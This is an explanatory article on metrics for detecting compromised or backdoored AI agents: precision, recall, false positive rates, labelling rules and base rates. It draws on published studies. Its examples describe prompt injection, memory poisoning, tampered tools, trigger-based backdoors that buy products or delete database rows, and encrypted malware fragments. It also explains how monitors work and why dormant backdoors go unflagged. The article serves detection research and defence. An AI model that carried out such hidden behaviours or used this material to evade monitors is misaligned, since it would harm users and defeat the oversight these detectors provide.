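# Evaluation metrics for detecting compromised or backdoored AI agents

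## Compromised agents, detectors and the four basic metrics

Evaluation metrics for detecting compromised AI agents measure how well detection software, called a detector, distinguishes agents under an attacker's influence from benign agents, which work as their owners intended. A defence often acts on the detector's verdicts, and may isolate a flagged agent from other agents, reset it or correct its output. If the detector passes a compromised agent, the attack continues, and if it flags a benign one, the defence disrupts legitimate work. The basic metrics are all calculated from counts of these errors and of correct verdicts, and they differ mainly in what they divide the counts by.

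### Agents and the ways attackers compromise them

An AI agent is a program in which a generative model, usually a large language model (LLM), chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a mail client, a database or a web browser. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one such model plus the scaffolding software that equips it with tools. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into the underlying model, a role, a memory (earlier exchanges and outside knowledge) and a set of tools. This division is useful here because attackers have compromised agents through the model, the memory and the tools.

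*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines such a system as one with at least two participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. Under this definition, two agents can run on the same model and still count as two, while a planner, a critic and a verifier that all work inside one participant count as one. The definition matters for measurement because it determines how many agents a detector can classify correctly or incorrectly.

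The best-known way to compromise an agent is to insert malicious instructions into data it may take in, so that it carries out harmful actions its user never asked for. NIST calls this agent hijacking, and the more general name is indirect prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, gives the example of a phishing email containing a prompt that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Such attacks have also happened outside the laboratory. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks from a software-security community, reports that hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data in an incident known as EchoLeak.

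Attackers can also poison an agent's memory by inserting false records of past conversations or corrupting a database the agent retrieves facts from. The agent then treats the false content as its own history or as reference material. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as an example, and note that poisoned memory can change behaviour long after the initial attack.

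In a tampered-tool attack, the attacker alters a tool, its description or its output. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to modify contracts and approve payments. The attack is hard to detect from the audit log, the obvious place to look for evidence, because the log shows a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do.

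A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors by training agents on data that was half poisoned. A shopping agent bought Adidas sneakers whenever the instruction contained the word "sneaker", and a database agent deleted rows in response to the word "update". The trigger can also be in the agent's environment, such as a specific file in a directory.

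A backdoor can be planted outside the model itself. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) injected triggers into an agent's planning, memory or tools and tracked them through the agent's later steps. With a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted in about 44% of the planning attacks, 60% of the tool attacks and 78% of the memory attacks. So the routes of compromise overlap, and a poisoned memory entry may well be the trigger of a backdoor. For a detector, a backdoored agent differs from other compromised agents because its behaviour shows no sign of the backdoor until the trigger appears.

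A compromised agent in a multi-agent system can spread the damage through messages that other agents read and act on. *INFA-Guard* (2026), a defence designed for this problem, distinguishes attack agents, which the attacker controls directly, from infected agents, which attack agents have compromised.

### What a detector reads, and how a score becomes a verdict

Detectors differ in the evidence they use. Some analyse the messages that agents exchange. The detector of Wang and colleagues treats a multi-agent system as a graph, with agents as nodes and their communication channels as links. After each round of dialogue, it converts the text on the nodes and links into lists of numbers, and a graph neural network combines each agent's record with those of its neighbours. The detector then outputs the probability that each agent is under attack, and the defence cuts the outgoing links of the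 agents it flags as risky.

Other detectors use action traces, the logs of what an agent did. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, describe a trace as a sequence of steps, each consisting of a tool's name, the arguments of the call and the result. Of the detectors they tested, those that use the least information receive only the tool names, the number of arguments and the length of the results. AlignmentCheck, an openly released monitor, has an LLM compare each new action with the original request and the steps already taken, and flag any action that seems to serve a purpose other than the user's. The version they tested does not receive the tools' results, so it has no access to the injected text. ReAgent, developed by Li and colleagues, also uses the agent's written reasoning. It checks whether each action fits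 the thought before it, then reconstructs the user's instruction from the thoughts alone and compares the reconstruction with the original.

A third source of evidence is the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while it generates text. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) averages the final-layer activations of agents known to be benign into a prototype, then measures how far each agent's activations are from it. This requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on agents that run on a closed commercial service. Finally, a check can examine the model's weights, the parameters fixed by training, before the agent does any work.

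Most of these detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold to reach a verdict. In the notation of Abbasi and colleagues, a detector assigns the trace τ a score f(τ) and flags it when f(τ) ≥ θ, where θ is the threshold. Xu and colleagues use one minus the cosine similarity between an agent's activations and the benign prototype, so an agent that closely matches the prototype scores near zero. They flag anything above 0.12. At a threshold of 0.08, the same detector flagged 12% of benign agents, and at 0.16 it missed 15% of compromised ones. A reported recall or false positive rate therefore describes a detector at one threshold.

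ReAgent is an exception because it has no threshold to adjust. It prompts the agent's own model to judge whether two texts are consistent and uses the yes-or-no answer as its verdict. Li and colleagues chose this design partly because it is hard to find a suitable threshold for a given task. ReAgent's verdicts are still counted in the same table of outcomes as those of other detectors.

### The four outcomes

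Take 1,000 agents, 20 of them compromised, and a detector that flags 90% of compromised agents and 5% of benign ones. Ninety per cent of 20 is 18, so two compromised agents slip through. Five per cent of the 980 benign agents is 49, and the other 931 pass. Every agent falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compromised | 18 true positives (TP) | 2 false negatives (FN) | 20 |
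| Benign | 49 false positives (FP) | 931 true negatives (TN) | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means only that the detector raised an alarm, and "true" or "false" indicates whether the detector was right. A false negative is therefore a compromised agent that the detector did not flag.

Filling in the table requires knowing the detector's verdict on each agent and whether that agent is actually compromised. Evaluators usually know which agents are compromised because they staged the attack. In deployment, operators know only the column totals, 67 flagged and 933 passed, and whatever they learn from investigating the flagged agents.

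### Accuracy, precision, recall and false positive rate

The four basic metrics are fractions made from these cells. Each is also a probability, for an agent drawn at random from the 1,000:

| Metric | Formula | As a probability | The question | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | P(verdict is right) | How often is the detector right? | 949 / 1,000 = 94.9% |
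| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | P(compromised, given flagged) | How likely is a flagged agent to be compromised? | 18 / 67 = 26.9% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | P(flagged, given compromised) | How likely is the detector to catch a compromised agent? | 18 / 20 = 90% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | P(flagged, given benign) | How likely is a benign agent to set off an alarm? | 49 / 980 = 5% |

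Higher values are better for the first three metrics but worse for the false positive rate. Recall is also called the true positive rate. Its complement, the false negative rate, is the share of compromised agents that the detector misses, here 2 of 20, or 10%.

Precision and recall are easy to confuse, and they share a numerator, the 18 compromised agents that the detector flagged. Recall is the fraction of compromised agents that were flagged, while precision is the fraction of flagged agents that are compromised. A security team deciding whether to believe an alert needs the precision, which is not the 90% figure on the detector's data sheet.

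Confusing precision with the false positive rate is more damaging. Both depend on the same 49 false positives. The false positive rate divides them by all 980 benign agents, which gives 5%. Precision is the share of the 67 flagged agents that are actually compromised. The 49 false positives make up 73% of those 67, so precision is 27%. A reader who takes "a false positive rate of 5%" to mean "5% of the alarms are false" would underestimate the share of false alarms in this example by a factor of nearly fifteen.

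Because the metrics have different denominators, they also require different test data. The false positive rate involves only benign agents, so it can be measured in a test with no attacks. *AgentShield* (2026), which presents a detector for tool-using agents, runs all 97 user tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark five times with the detector on and no attacker present. This gives 485 benign runs in which any alarm is a false positive. Recall requires only compromised agents, while precision requires both kinds in one pool and varies with their proportions.

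Xu and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' detector against stealthy prompt injections in a question-answering task and measured a recall of 82%, a false positive rate of 20% and a precision of 72%. Its false positive rate is four times that of the detector in the running example and its recall is lower, yet its precision is far higher. This is because up to 40% of the agents in the test population were compromised, compared with 2% in the running example.

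Accuracy is the fraction of all verdicts that are right, and it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Of the 949 right verdicts in the example, 931 are for benign agents that the detector left alone. A detector that never flagged any agent would get all 980 benign agents right and score 98%, higher than the working detector's 94.9%. Its recall and false positive rate would both be zero, and its precision would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an evaluation of tools that look for unsanctioned agents on company computers, leaves one detector off its plot of precision against recall because that detector flagged nothing.

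Evaluations often report these quantities under other names. *AgentShield* reports a "detection rate", the share of attacks that raise an alarm. It distinguishes this from the attack success rate, the share in which the agent carried out the attacker's action, because an attack can raise an alarm even if it fails. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), whose system blocks suspicious actions, reports an "attack block rate" in place of recall and a "utility success rate", the share of benign traces that the system lets through. The false positive rate in per cent is 100 minus the utility success rate.

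The term "attack success rate" has more than one meaning. Li and colleagues define it as how often malicious behaviour evades detection, which is a false negative rate, so their figure of 4% for one attack on a database agent corresponds to a recall of 96%. Xu and colleagues use it for how often an attack achieves its aim with the defence running. Recall cannot be calculated from that rate, because an attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the detector. The unit being counted also varies. Wang and colleagues classify each agent after every round of dialogue, whereas Abbasi and colleagues give one verdict per finished session.

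## Deciding what to count and how to label it

Before evaluators can fill in the four cells, they have to choose a unit and a labelling rule. The unit is the thing that receives a verdict, and may be a tool's output, a step, a session, an agent or a whole model. The labelling rule determines which items count as compromised. Either choice can change a detector's scores a great deal, even if the detector stays the same. In one evaluation below, the same verdicts give a false positive rate of 0.4% or 10.5%, depending on the labels.

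### The unit, and how false alarms add up

| Unit | What receives one verdict | What a false positive is |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | The text that one tool call returns | A harmless result that never reaches the agent |
| Step | One action and its result | A legitimate action that the defence blocks |
| Session | Everything an agent does on one task | A legitimate task that the defence stops |
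| Agent | One agent, after a round of dialogue or over its whole working life | A benign agent that the defence isolates or resets |
| Model | One set of weights | A clean model that nobody deploys |

These units nest. A session contains many steps, an agent works through many sessions, and many agents can run on one model. A detector that checks small units therefore has many chances to disrupt a large one.

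Let f be the false positive rate per check, and suppose for now that errors on different checks are independent. A benign session passes one check with probability 1 − f and passes all n of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

which is close to n × f as long as that product is small. With f at 5%, ten checks give a 40% chance of a false alarm and twenty give 64%. If the running example's 5% were a rate per step and every agent took ten steps, about 393 benign agents would set off at least one alarm, instead of 49. To keep the rate per agent at 5% over twenty steps, the detector would need a rate per step of about 0.26%.

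Recall compounds in the same way. If a compromised session contains three injected tool outputs and the detector catches each with probability 50%, it catches at least one of them 87.5% of the time. Scoring sessions instead of outputs therefore tends to raise both recall and the false positive rate. Prevalence also changes. If one in ten steps by each of the 20 compromised agents is malicious, 2% of the agents are compromised but only 0.2% of the steps are malicious.

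Real false alarms may not be independent, and the formula can be tested with data from Liu (2026), *Passing the Test You Trained On*. The detectors in this evaluation are mostly small classifiers that screen each tool output before the agent reads it. Liu replayed the tool calls that solve each of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attack present and no LLM choosing the actions. This produced 339 benign outputs, about 3.5 per task. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs, because the defence would then drop the output or stop the task and ask a human. In one false alarm, the detector PIGuard gave a bank's confirmation of a password change a score of 1.00, against a threshold of 0.5.

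The table compares the measured share of blocked tasks with what the formula gives for 3.5 checks:

| Detector | Benign outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, by the formula | Tasks blocked, as measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |

For both ProtectAI detectors the formula is nearly right. It overshoots for PIGuard because PIGuard's false alarms cluster in some tasks, and a task with three false alarms is still only one blocked task. The clustering is stronger still for Prompt Guard 1, which flags the most outputs of the four and yet blocks fewer tasks than ProtectAI v2 or PIGuard. Ranking these detectors by outputs and ranking them by tasks would lead to different purchases. (Tasks also vary in length, which pulls the measured share below the formula's,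 but all four detectors screened the same 97 tasks, so length alone can't explain why they differ from one another.)

The formula is a reasonable first guess when only a rate per check is available, but an evaluator who has the raw verdicts should count the larger unit directly. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) define the false alarm rate as the probability that the score of a good trajectory, meaning an agent's full sequence of actions, crosses the threshold at any step. Because a score crosses the threshold at some step exactly when its maximum does, they record each trajectory's highest score and set the threshold on those maxima. This requires no assumption about independence between steps. Their method looks for agents heading towards a wrong answer rather than compromised ones, but the same definition applies to both.

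Liu's detectors all classify an agent's inputs, not the agent itself. Flagging an injected calendar entry counts as a true positive even if the agent would have ignored the injection, and an agent with a backdoor in its weights can misbehave after reading inputs that contain no injection. Recall on tool outputs therefore doesn't measure recall on compromised agents. The figures for blocked tasks also assume that an agent can't finish its task without the missing output. No agent took part in the replay, and a real one might sometimes finish anyway.

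### Labelling tool outputs

Even something as simple as a tool output can be mislabeled. Liu first labeled an output as injected if it contained the attacker's text word for word. But AgentDojo reformats tool results before passing them on, which breaks long injected texts across lines. As a result, the search missed every output that carried one of the three attack templates, and those outputs were labeled as benign.

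Labeling injected outputs as benign would have made a detector that caught them look worse. The final version of this test set has 585 benign outputs and 432 injected ones, 144 from each of three templates. If 144 of the injected outputs were labeled benign, a flawless detector would appear to have a false positive rate of 144 / (585 + 144), or about 20%.

Liu's remedy was to replay each tool call in the clean environment and again with the attack in place, then label the output as injected if the two results differ. This works well because the replay involves no LLM, so only the attack can cause a difference. Agents are harder to label because their behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to the attack.

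### Attack agents, infected agents and honest mistakes

When an evaluator plants attack agents in a group, their labels are known from the start. The difficulty lies with the agents that they influence. In *INFA-Guard*, an agent counts as infected at round k if it is not an attack agent, gave a right answer at round 0 and gives a wrong one at round k. In symbols, the infected set is

I_k = { v ∉ V_atk : J(R_v⁽⁰⁾) = 1 and J(R_v⁽ᵏ⁾) = 0 }

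where V_atk is the set of attack agents, R_v⁽ᵏ⁾ is the response of agent v at round k, and J is a judge that returns 0 if the attack has succeeded on that response and 1 if it has not.

Suppose a group of ten agents contains two attack agents and three infected ones. One detector flags exactly those five, and another flags only the two attack agents. Their scores depend on whether infected agents count as compromised:

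| | Only attack agents count | Attack and infected agents count |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that flags all five | Precision 40%, recall 100%, FPR 37.5% | Precision 100%, recall 100%, FPR 0% |
| Detector that flags the two attack agents | Precision 100%, recall 100%, FPR 0% | Precision 100%, recall 40%, FPR 0% |

Each detector is perfect under one rule and poor under the other. The top left cell is 37.5% because that rule labels eight agents benign, and the three infected agents among them count as false positives.

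Published work does not agree on whether to count only the initial attackers or also the agents they corrupt later. Wang and colleagues represent the set of attacked agents as growing each round, as harmful messages corrupt more of the group. Yet *INFA-Guard* lists their detector among those that target only the initial attackers. Because research groups can evidently interpret the same detector's target differently, anyone comparing their scores needs to check which agents the data labels as compromised.

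Evaluators have good reason to count infected agents as well as attack agents. In experiments for *INFA-Guard*, a defence that dealt only with attack agents left the attack success rate after three rounds 11% higher for memory attacks, and 30% higher for tool attacks, than one that dealt with both groups. The infected agents kept spreading the attacker's message. But INFA-Guard replaces attack agents and only rewrites the replies of infected ones, so confusing the two leads to the wrong remedy, and a single "compromised" label would hide that error. For a defence like this, the evaluator should label agents as attack, infected or benign and report each kind of confusion between them.

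The rule for infection is also weak because it considers only an agent's answers, not what caused them. In the memory-attack tests, an LLM judge is prompted only to check whether the answer matches the correct one. An agent that abandons a right answer therefore counts as infected even if no attacker prompted the change.

This can happen often. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models questions and then told them to double-check their answers. With no other agent and no new information, the models changed 10.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. When the second request included six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully, the figure was 19.7%. If the eight non-attacking agents in the example all began with right answers and flipped at the lower rate, an average of 0.8 of them would be counted as "infected" without any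 attack. The models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may well change their answers less often, so the 10.3% shouldn't be subtracted from results for other models.

Honest peers can also mislead an agent. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) analyses debates between language models and reports that the models changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse. An agent that adopts an honest peer's mistake meets the definition of infection just as an agent persuaded by an attacker does.

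Such labels can even penalise a detector for being right. The detector in *INFA-Guard* is based on the assumption that infection must come from a neighbour. It withdraws an infected mark if the agent has no suspicious neighbours, is far from any known attacker and shows no rising trend in its score. This is sensible if infection means contagion, but the definition doesn't require a neighbour to be involved, so an isolated agent that makes an ordinary mistake still counts as infected. When the detector correctly clears this agent, the evaluation records a false negative.

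The rule also never counts an agent as infected if it starts with a wrong answer, even if it later repeats the attacker's message. When the judge checks only the answer, an agent that answers correctly while leaking a file is still labeled benign.

Attack success rates mix the same causes. Wang and colleagues count every agent that behaves maliciously or incorrectly. On commonsense questions, with GPT-4o-mini agents communicating in a chain, their attack success rate is 29% at round 0, before the agents communicate. After three rounds it is 46% without the defence and 27.5% with it. The rate with the defence is about the same as the rate of wrong answers at the start, so it is a poor measure of how much of the attack gets through.

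Comparing each attacked run with a clean one also helps here. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. It runs every task twice with the same model settings, starting files and random seed, so that only the attack differs. The attack success rate excludes tasks that the group gets wrong in the clean run, since the attack cannot have caused those errors. The same comparison would give a better rule for infection, counting an agent as infected at round k if its answer at that round is right in the clean run and wrong in the attacked one.

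Pairing does not remove chance entirely. The debating agents' wording in MADBench is partly random, so two clean runs may well disagree. Running the clean version twice and counting the disagreements would show how many "infections" to expect from chance alone.

That check matters because the real effect on individual agents can be small. When three of five agents colluded in these debates, only 3.26% of the honest agents that began with a right answer switched to a wrong one. A background rate like the one Hu and Qu measured would hide an effect that small. But the group's final answer turned wrong on 28.3% of the tasks it had got right without the attack, since the colluders were already a majority and had little need to persuade the honest agents. A detector scored on infected agents would have had little to find in those runs, even though the attack considerably harmed the system as a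 whole.

### Attacks that fail

An attacker may also reach an agent and achieve nothing. The decision whether to label that agent, or that run, as compromised affects published false positive rates more than any other labelling decision.

Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a collection of runs that shows the effect clearly. In their system, a manager agent divides a task among three sub-agents, each with its own tools. The attacker has poisoned four tool calls so that each returns its genuine result followed by one encrypted fragment of a malicious program. The agents work normally while the fragments accumulate in their memories. After the run ends, a component outside the agents gathers and decrypts the fragments, then executes the program if all four are present.

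The researchers ran the system with five language models and two sets of tools, with and without the poisoning. Of the 2,082 runs, 1,101 contained no fragment. In the other 981, the program executed in 428 and failed to assemble or execute in 553. Only the 428 count as unsafe. The share of injected runs that count as unsafe ranged from 14.5% to 72%, depending on the model behind the agents.

The detector reads a run as it unfolds and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 99.1% of the successful attacks. Its false alarm rate was 0.4% (about 4 runs) on runs without fragments of a malicious program, 30.7% (about 170 runs) on runs where the injection failed, and 10.5% overall. Nearly all the runs counted as false alarms were therefore ones in which poisoned tools had planted such fragments.

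The same verdicts support three quite different reports:

| Labelling rule | Compromised runs | Recall | Precision | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The program executed | 428 | 99.1% | 70.9% | 10.5% |
| At least one fragment entered the run | 981 | 60.6% | 99.3% | 0.4% |
| The program executed, with failed injections left out of the test | 428 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.4% |

The right choice depends on what the alarm is for. The second rule suits someone who wants to find poisoned tools. Under it, the 170 alarms are correct, and the detector's weakness is the 383 failed injections it missed. For someone who only wants to prevent the program from executing, those 170 alarms stopped runs that would have ended harmlessly. Even then, it seems harsh to call them mistakes, since the program assembles only after the last step and nobody watching the run could have known it would fail.

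The third rule is misleading because it removes the hard cases and so combines the best figures from the other two. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell that those cases are missing. A test set containing only successful attacks and entirely clean runs has the same effect, even if its makers didn't mean to exclude anything.

Fernandez Arias and colleagues report both rates and the pooled figure, so readers can apply whichever rule suits their purpose. This matters most for another version of their detector, trained on partial runs to make it fire earlier. It flags 1.1% of the runs without fragments and 27.6% of all the runs labelled safe, which implies that it flags about four in five failed injections. A summary could give either 1.1% or 27.6% as "the false alarm rate", although the second is about 25 times the first.

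### Backdoors whose trigger never appears

In some runs in this collection, the agent had poisoned tools available but did not call them, so no fragment entered the run. Fernandez Arias and colleagues count these runs as uninjected. That label is reasonable for the run but would be wrong for the system, since its tools are still poisoned and the next task may well call one.

A backdoored agent raises the same problem. Suppose the shopping agent with the "sneaker" trigger handles 100 requests, two of which mention sneakers, and a monitor that reads action traces flags only those two sessions. If the labels reflect what happened in each session, the monitor's recall is 100%. If every session of a backdoored agent counts as compromised, recall falls to 2%, because the other 98 sessions contained nothing to detect. If the agent as a whole gets one verdict and a single alarm is enough to flag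 it, the monitor has caught it, but only after the backdoor became active.

In the running example, suppose the two compromised agents that the detector missed have backdoors whose triggers did not come up during the test. They count as compromised under the definition of a backdoored agent, and recall is 90%. If labels instead depend on observed behaviour, both agents count as benign and recall rises to 100% (18 out of 18). The false positive rate barely changes, from 49 in 980 to 49 in 982. The 100% measures only how well the detector recognises misbehaviour that occurs, so an operator who took it to mean that no compromised agents remain would leave two in service.

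Labels should therefore match the unit. A backdoor is a property of the agent or its model and exists whether or not the trigger appears, so when the unit is the agent, failing to flag a dormant backdoor should count as a miss. A session's label should depend on whether the trigger appeared in that session. An evaluator who planted the backdoor knows both facts, and can record them separately and run the agent with and without the trigger. Recall with the trigger present shows how often a monitor detects the attack in progress. Without the trigger, a monitor that reads only behaviour will usually have no evidence of the backdoor. If its recall is still substantial, the evaluator should check the test data for an accidental clue, such as a difference in writing style caused by the training that planted the backdoor.

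## What an alarm means when few agents are compromised

Precision, unlike recall and the false positive rate, changes with the mix of compromised and benign agents, and test sets usually contain a far higher share of attacks than a security team is likely to meet. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces. In test sets that mixed benign examples with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. Anyone using such a detector has to recalculate its precision for the prevalence in deployment.

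### Precision at a given prevalence

Let R be recall, f the false positive rate and π the prevalence. An agent drawn at random is compromised and flagged with probability Rπ, and benign and flagged with probability f(1 − π). Every alarm arises in one of these two ways. By Bayes' theorem, precision is the share of alarms that arise in the first way:

P = Rπ / (Rπ + f(1 − π))

In the running example, Rπ is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and f(1 − π) is 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, which are the familiar 18 true and 49 false positives per 1,000 agents. The next table keeps the same detector and changes only the prevalence, for a population of 100,000 agents:

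| Prevalence | Compromised agents | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 26.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The last two rows have almost the same total number of alarms, although one population contains ten times as many compromised agents as the other. A steady stream of alarms is therefore poor evidence of an attack.

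Dividing the probability of a true alarm by that of a false one gives the same result in terms of odds:

P / (1 − P) = (R / f) × π / (1 − π)

When an alarm sounds, the odds that the agent is compromised rise by a factor of R/f, which is 18 for this detector. At 2% prevalence, the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 18 to 49. At 0.1%, they rise from 1 to 999 to 18 to 999. The alarm is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the starting odds are much lower at 0.1%.

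The ratio R/f also explains why a lower false positive rate does more for precision than a higher recall. Recall is already 90%, so even perfect recall would multiply the odds by only 1.11. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% multiplies them by ten, and further cuts may be possible:

| Change to the detector | Precision at 2% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|
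| None (recall 90%, FPR 5%) | 26.9% | 1.8% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 29.0% | 2.0% |
| FPR falls to 2.5% | 42.4% | 3.5% |
| FPR falls to 0.5% | 78.6% | 15.3% |

For half of all alarms to be real at 0.1% prevalence, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. (A detector with a recall of 10% is a different matter, since it has plenty of room to improve on that side too.)

The share of passed agents that are benign can make a detector look much better than it is. In the running example, 931 of the 933 agents that the detector passes are benign, or 99.8%. But 98% of all the agents were benign to begin with, so almost any detector could score above 98% on this measure. A pass is still useful, because it lowers the chance of compromise from 2% to 0.2%.

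### Axelsson's calculation

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's error rates alone, without considering how common the condition it detects is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to software that monitors computers for break-ins. He starts with the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

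He then imagines a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the prevalence of intrusive records is 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. (The 1999 paper gives this as "0.66%", but then says "about two thirds".) With a recall of 70%, which he considers more realistic, 58% are real.

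Axelsson groups the day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of the events are intrusions. At his false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector raises about one false alarm a day alongside two real ones. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of alarms would be real. He concludes that the false positive rate limits such a detector more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

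His 1-in-100,000 requirement is per event, so it shouldn't be applied to a detector that gives one verdict per agent. Suppose the installation has 24 users and each intrusion involves one of them. Counted by user and day, prevalence is 2 in 24, or about 8%. Each user generates some 4,000 events a day, so a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per event becomes roughly 4% per user per day. Precision is still about two thirds. An evaluator who converts only the prevalence or only the false positive rate to a new unit will calculate the wrong precision.

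The inputs are also guesses. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective and admits that he "somewhat skirted" the question of which unit to use. The paper also compares his requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to meeting it.

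### Whether operators ignore mostly false alarms

Axelsson also believed that a security officer would learn to ignore every alarm if precision were low, even if the officer had time to check them all. In 2000 he cited studies of operators in power stations and factories to support this, and noted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how the share of false alarms affects the people who judge them. Fifty-one participants, recruited at a university, each judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The paper calls this share the "false alarm rate", but it is one minus the detector's precision, not a false positive rate. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. It escalated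 a smaller share of the real alarms on average, 69% against 78%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The mean precision of the participants' decisions was 42% in that group, against 80% in the other.

Most of that last drop is the base-rate effect again rather than worse judgement, because a person sorting alarms is also a detector. Someone who escalates 78% of real alarms and 20% of false ones has a precision of 80% when half of the alarms are real and 39% when 14% are. The two groups were right about equally often, 75% and 76% of the time.

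The experiment doesn't settle Axelsson's claim. It lasted about an hour and the participants never learned whether their decisions were right, so they had little chance to discover that most alarms were false. In other experiments the paper reviews, people who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on its alarms at about those rates, which fits his view better.

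Evidence from working security teams is mixed. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. They describe how checking alarms can cause burnout and desensitisation, as Axelsson expected, but also cite an earlier study whose participants didn't consider false positives a significant problem. Their explanation is that analysts attribute most of these alarms to "benign triggers", events that do match a rule but have a legitimate cause.

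In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million security alerts from four years at a supercomputing centre. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attempts and 49% were benign triggers. Precision is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count as true positives, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. The centre's staff evidently kept looking for attacks, since over twenty years they detected 66% of the successful ones on the day they happened, though not always through these alerts.

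### A deployment estimate for backdoored agents

The same arithmetic applies to published results on AI agents. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 599 benign and 599 backdoored traces from agents running on six language models. The backdoored agents had either a few malicious examples in their context or tools that secretly copied data out. The detector classifies each trace using 51 features, such as the length of each step and the number of files read. Sanna trained it on traces from all six models, with the model's name as an extra feature, because detectors trained on one model did no better than chance on the others. Averaged over the models, precision was 92.9% and recall was 93.0%.

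Sanna then estimates how the detector would perform in a deployment with 10,000 sessions a day, of which 1% are backdoored. It would catch 93 of the 100 backdoored sessions and raise 703 false alarms, between seven and eight for every real one. Since 93 of its 796 alarms would be real, its precision would be about 12%, compared with 92.9% in the test.

The figure of 703 is 7.1% of the 9,900 benign sessions. That 7.1% is one minus the precision, but the estimate should use the false positive rate, which is the share of benign sessions that set off an alarm. The two happen to be nearly equal in this test, because each class has 599 traces and the detector, with these scores, flags about 600. Dividing the false positives by either number gives about 7.1%.

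If one in ten test traces were backdoored, the same precision and recall would imply a false positive rate of 0.8%, or about 78 false alarms in the deployment. The shortcut would still give 703, about nine times too many.

Sanna checked by hand that the trigger had fired in every backdoored trace, so the estimate applies to sessions in which a backdoor becomes active. The 1% therefore excludes sessions in which a backdoored agent behaves normally.

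### Recovering the false positive rate from published figures

Many evaluations publish precision and recall but no false positive rate. Solving the formula for precision recovers it:

f = R(1 − P)/P × π/(1 − π)

Here π is the prevalence in the test set, not in deployment. With equal classes the last factor is 1 and drops out. Applied to Sanna's results for each model, the formula gives:

| Model | Precision in the test | Recall | Recovered FPR | Implied accuracy | Precision at 1% prevalence |
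|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
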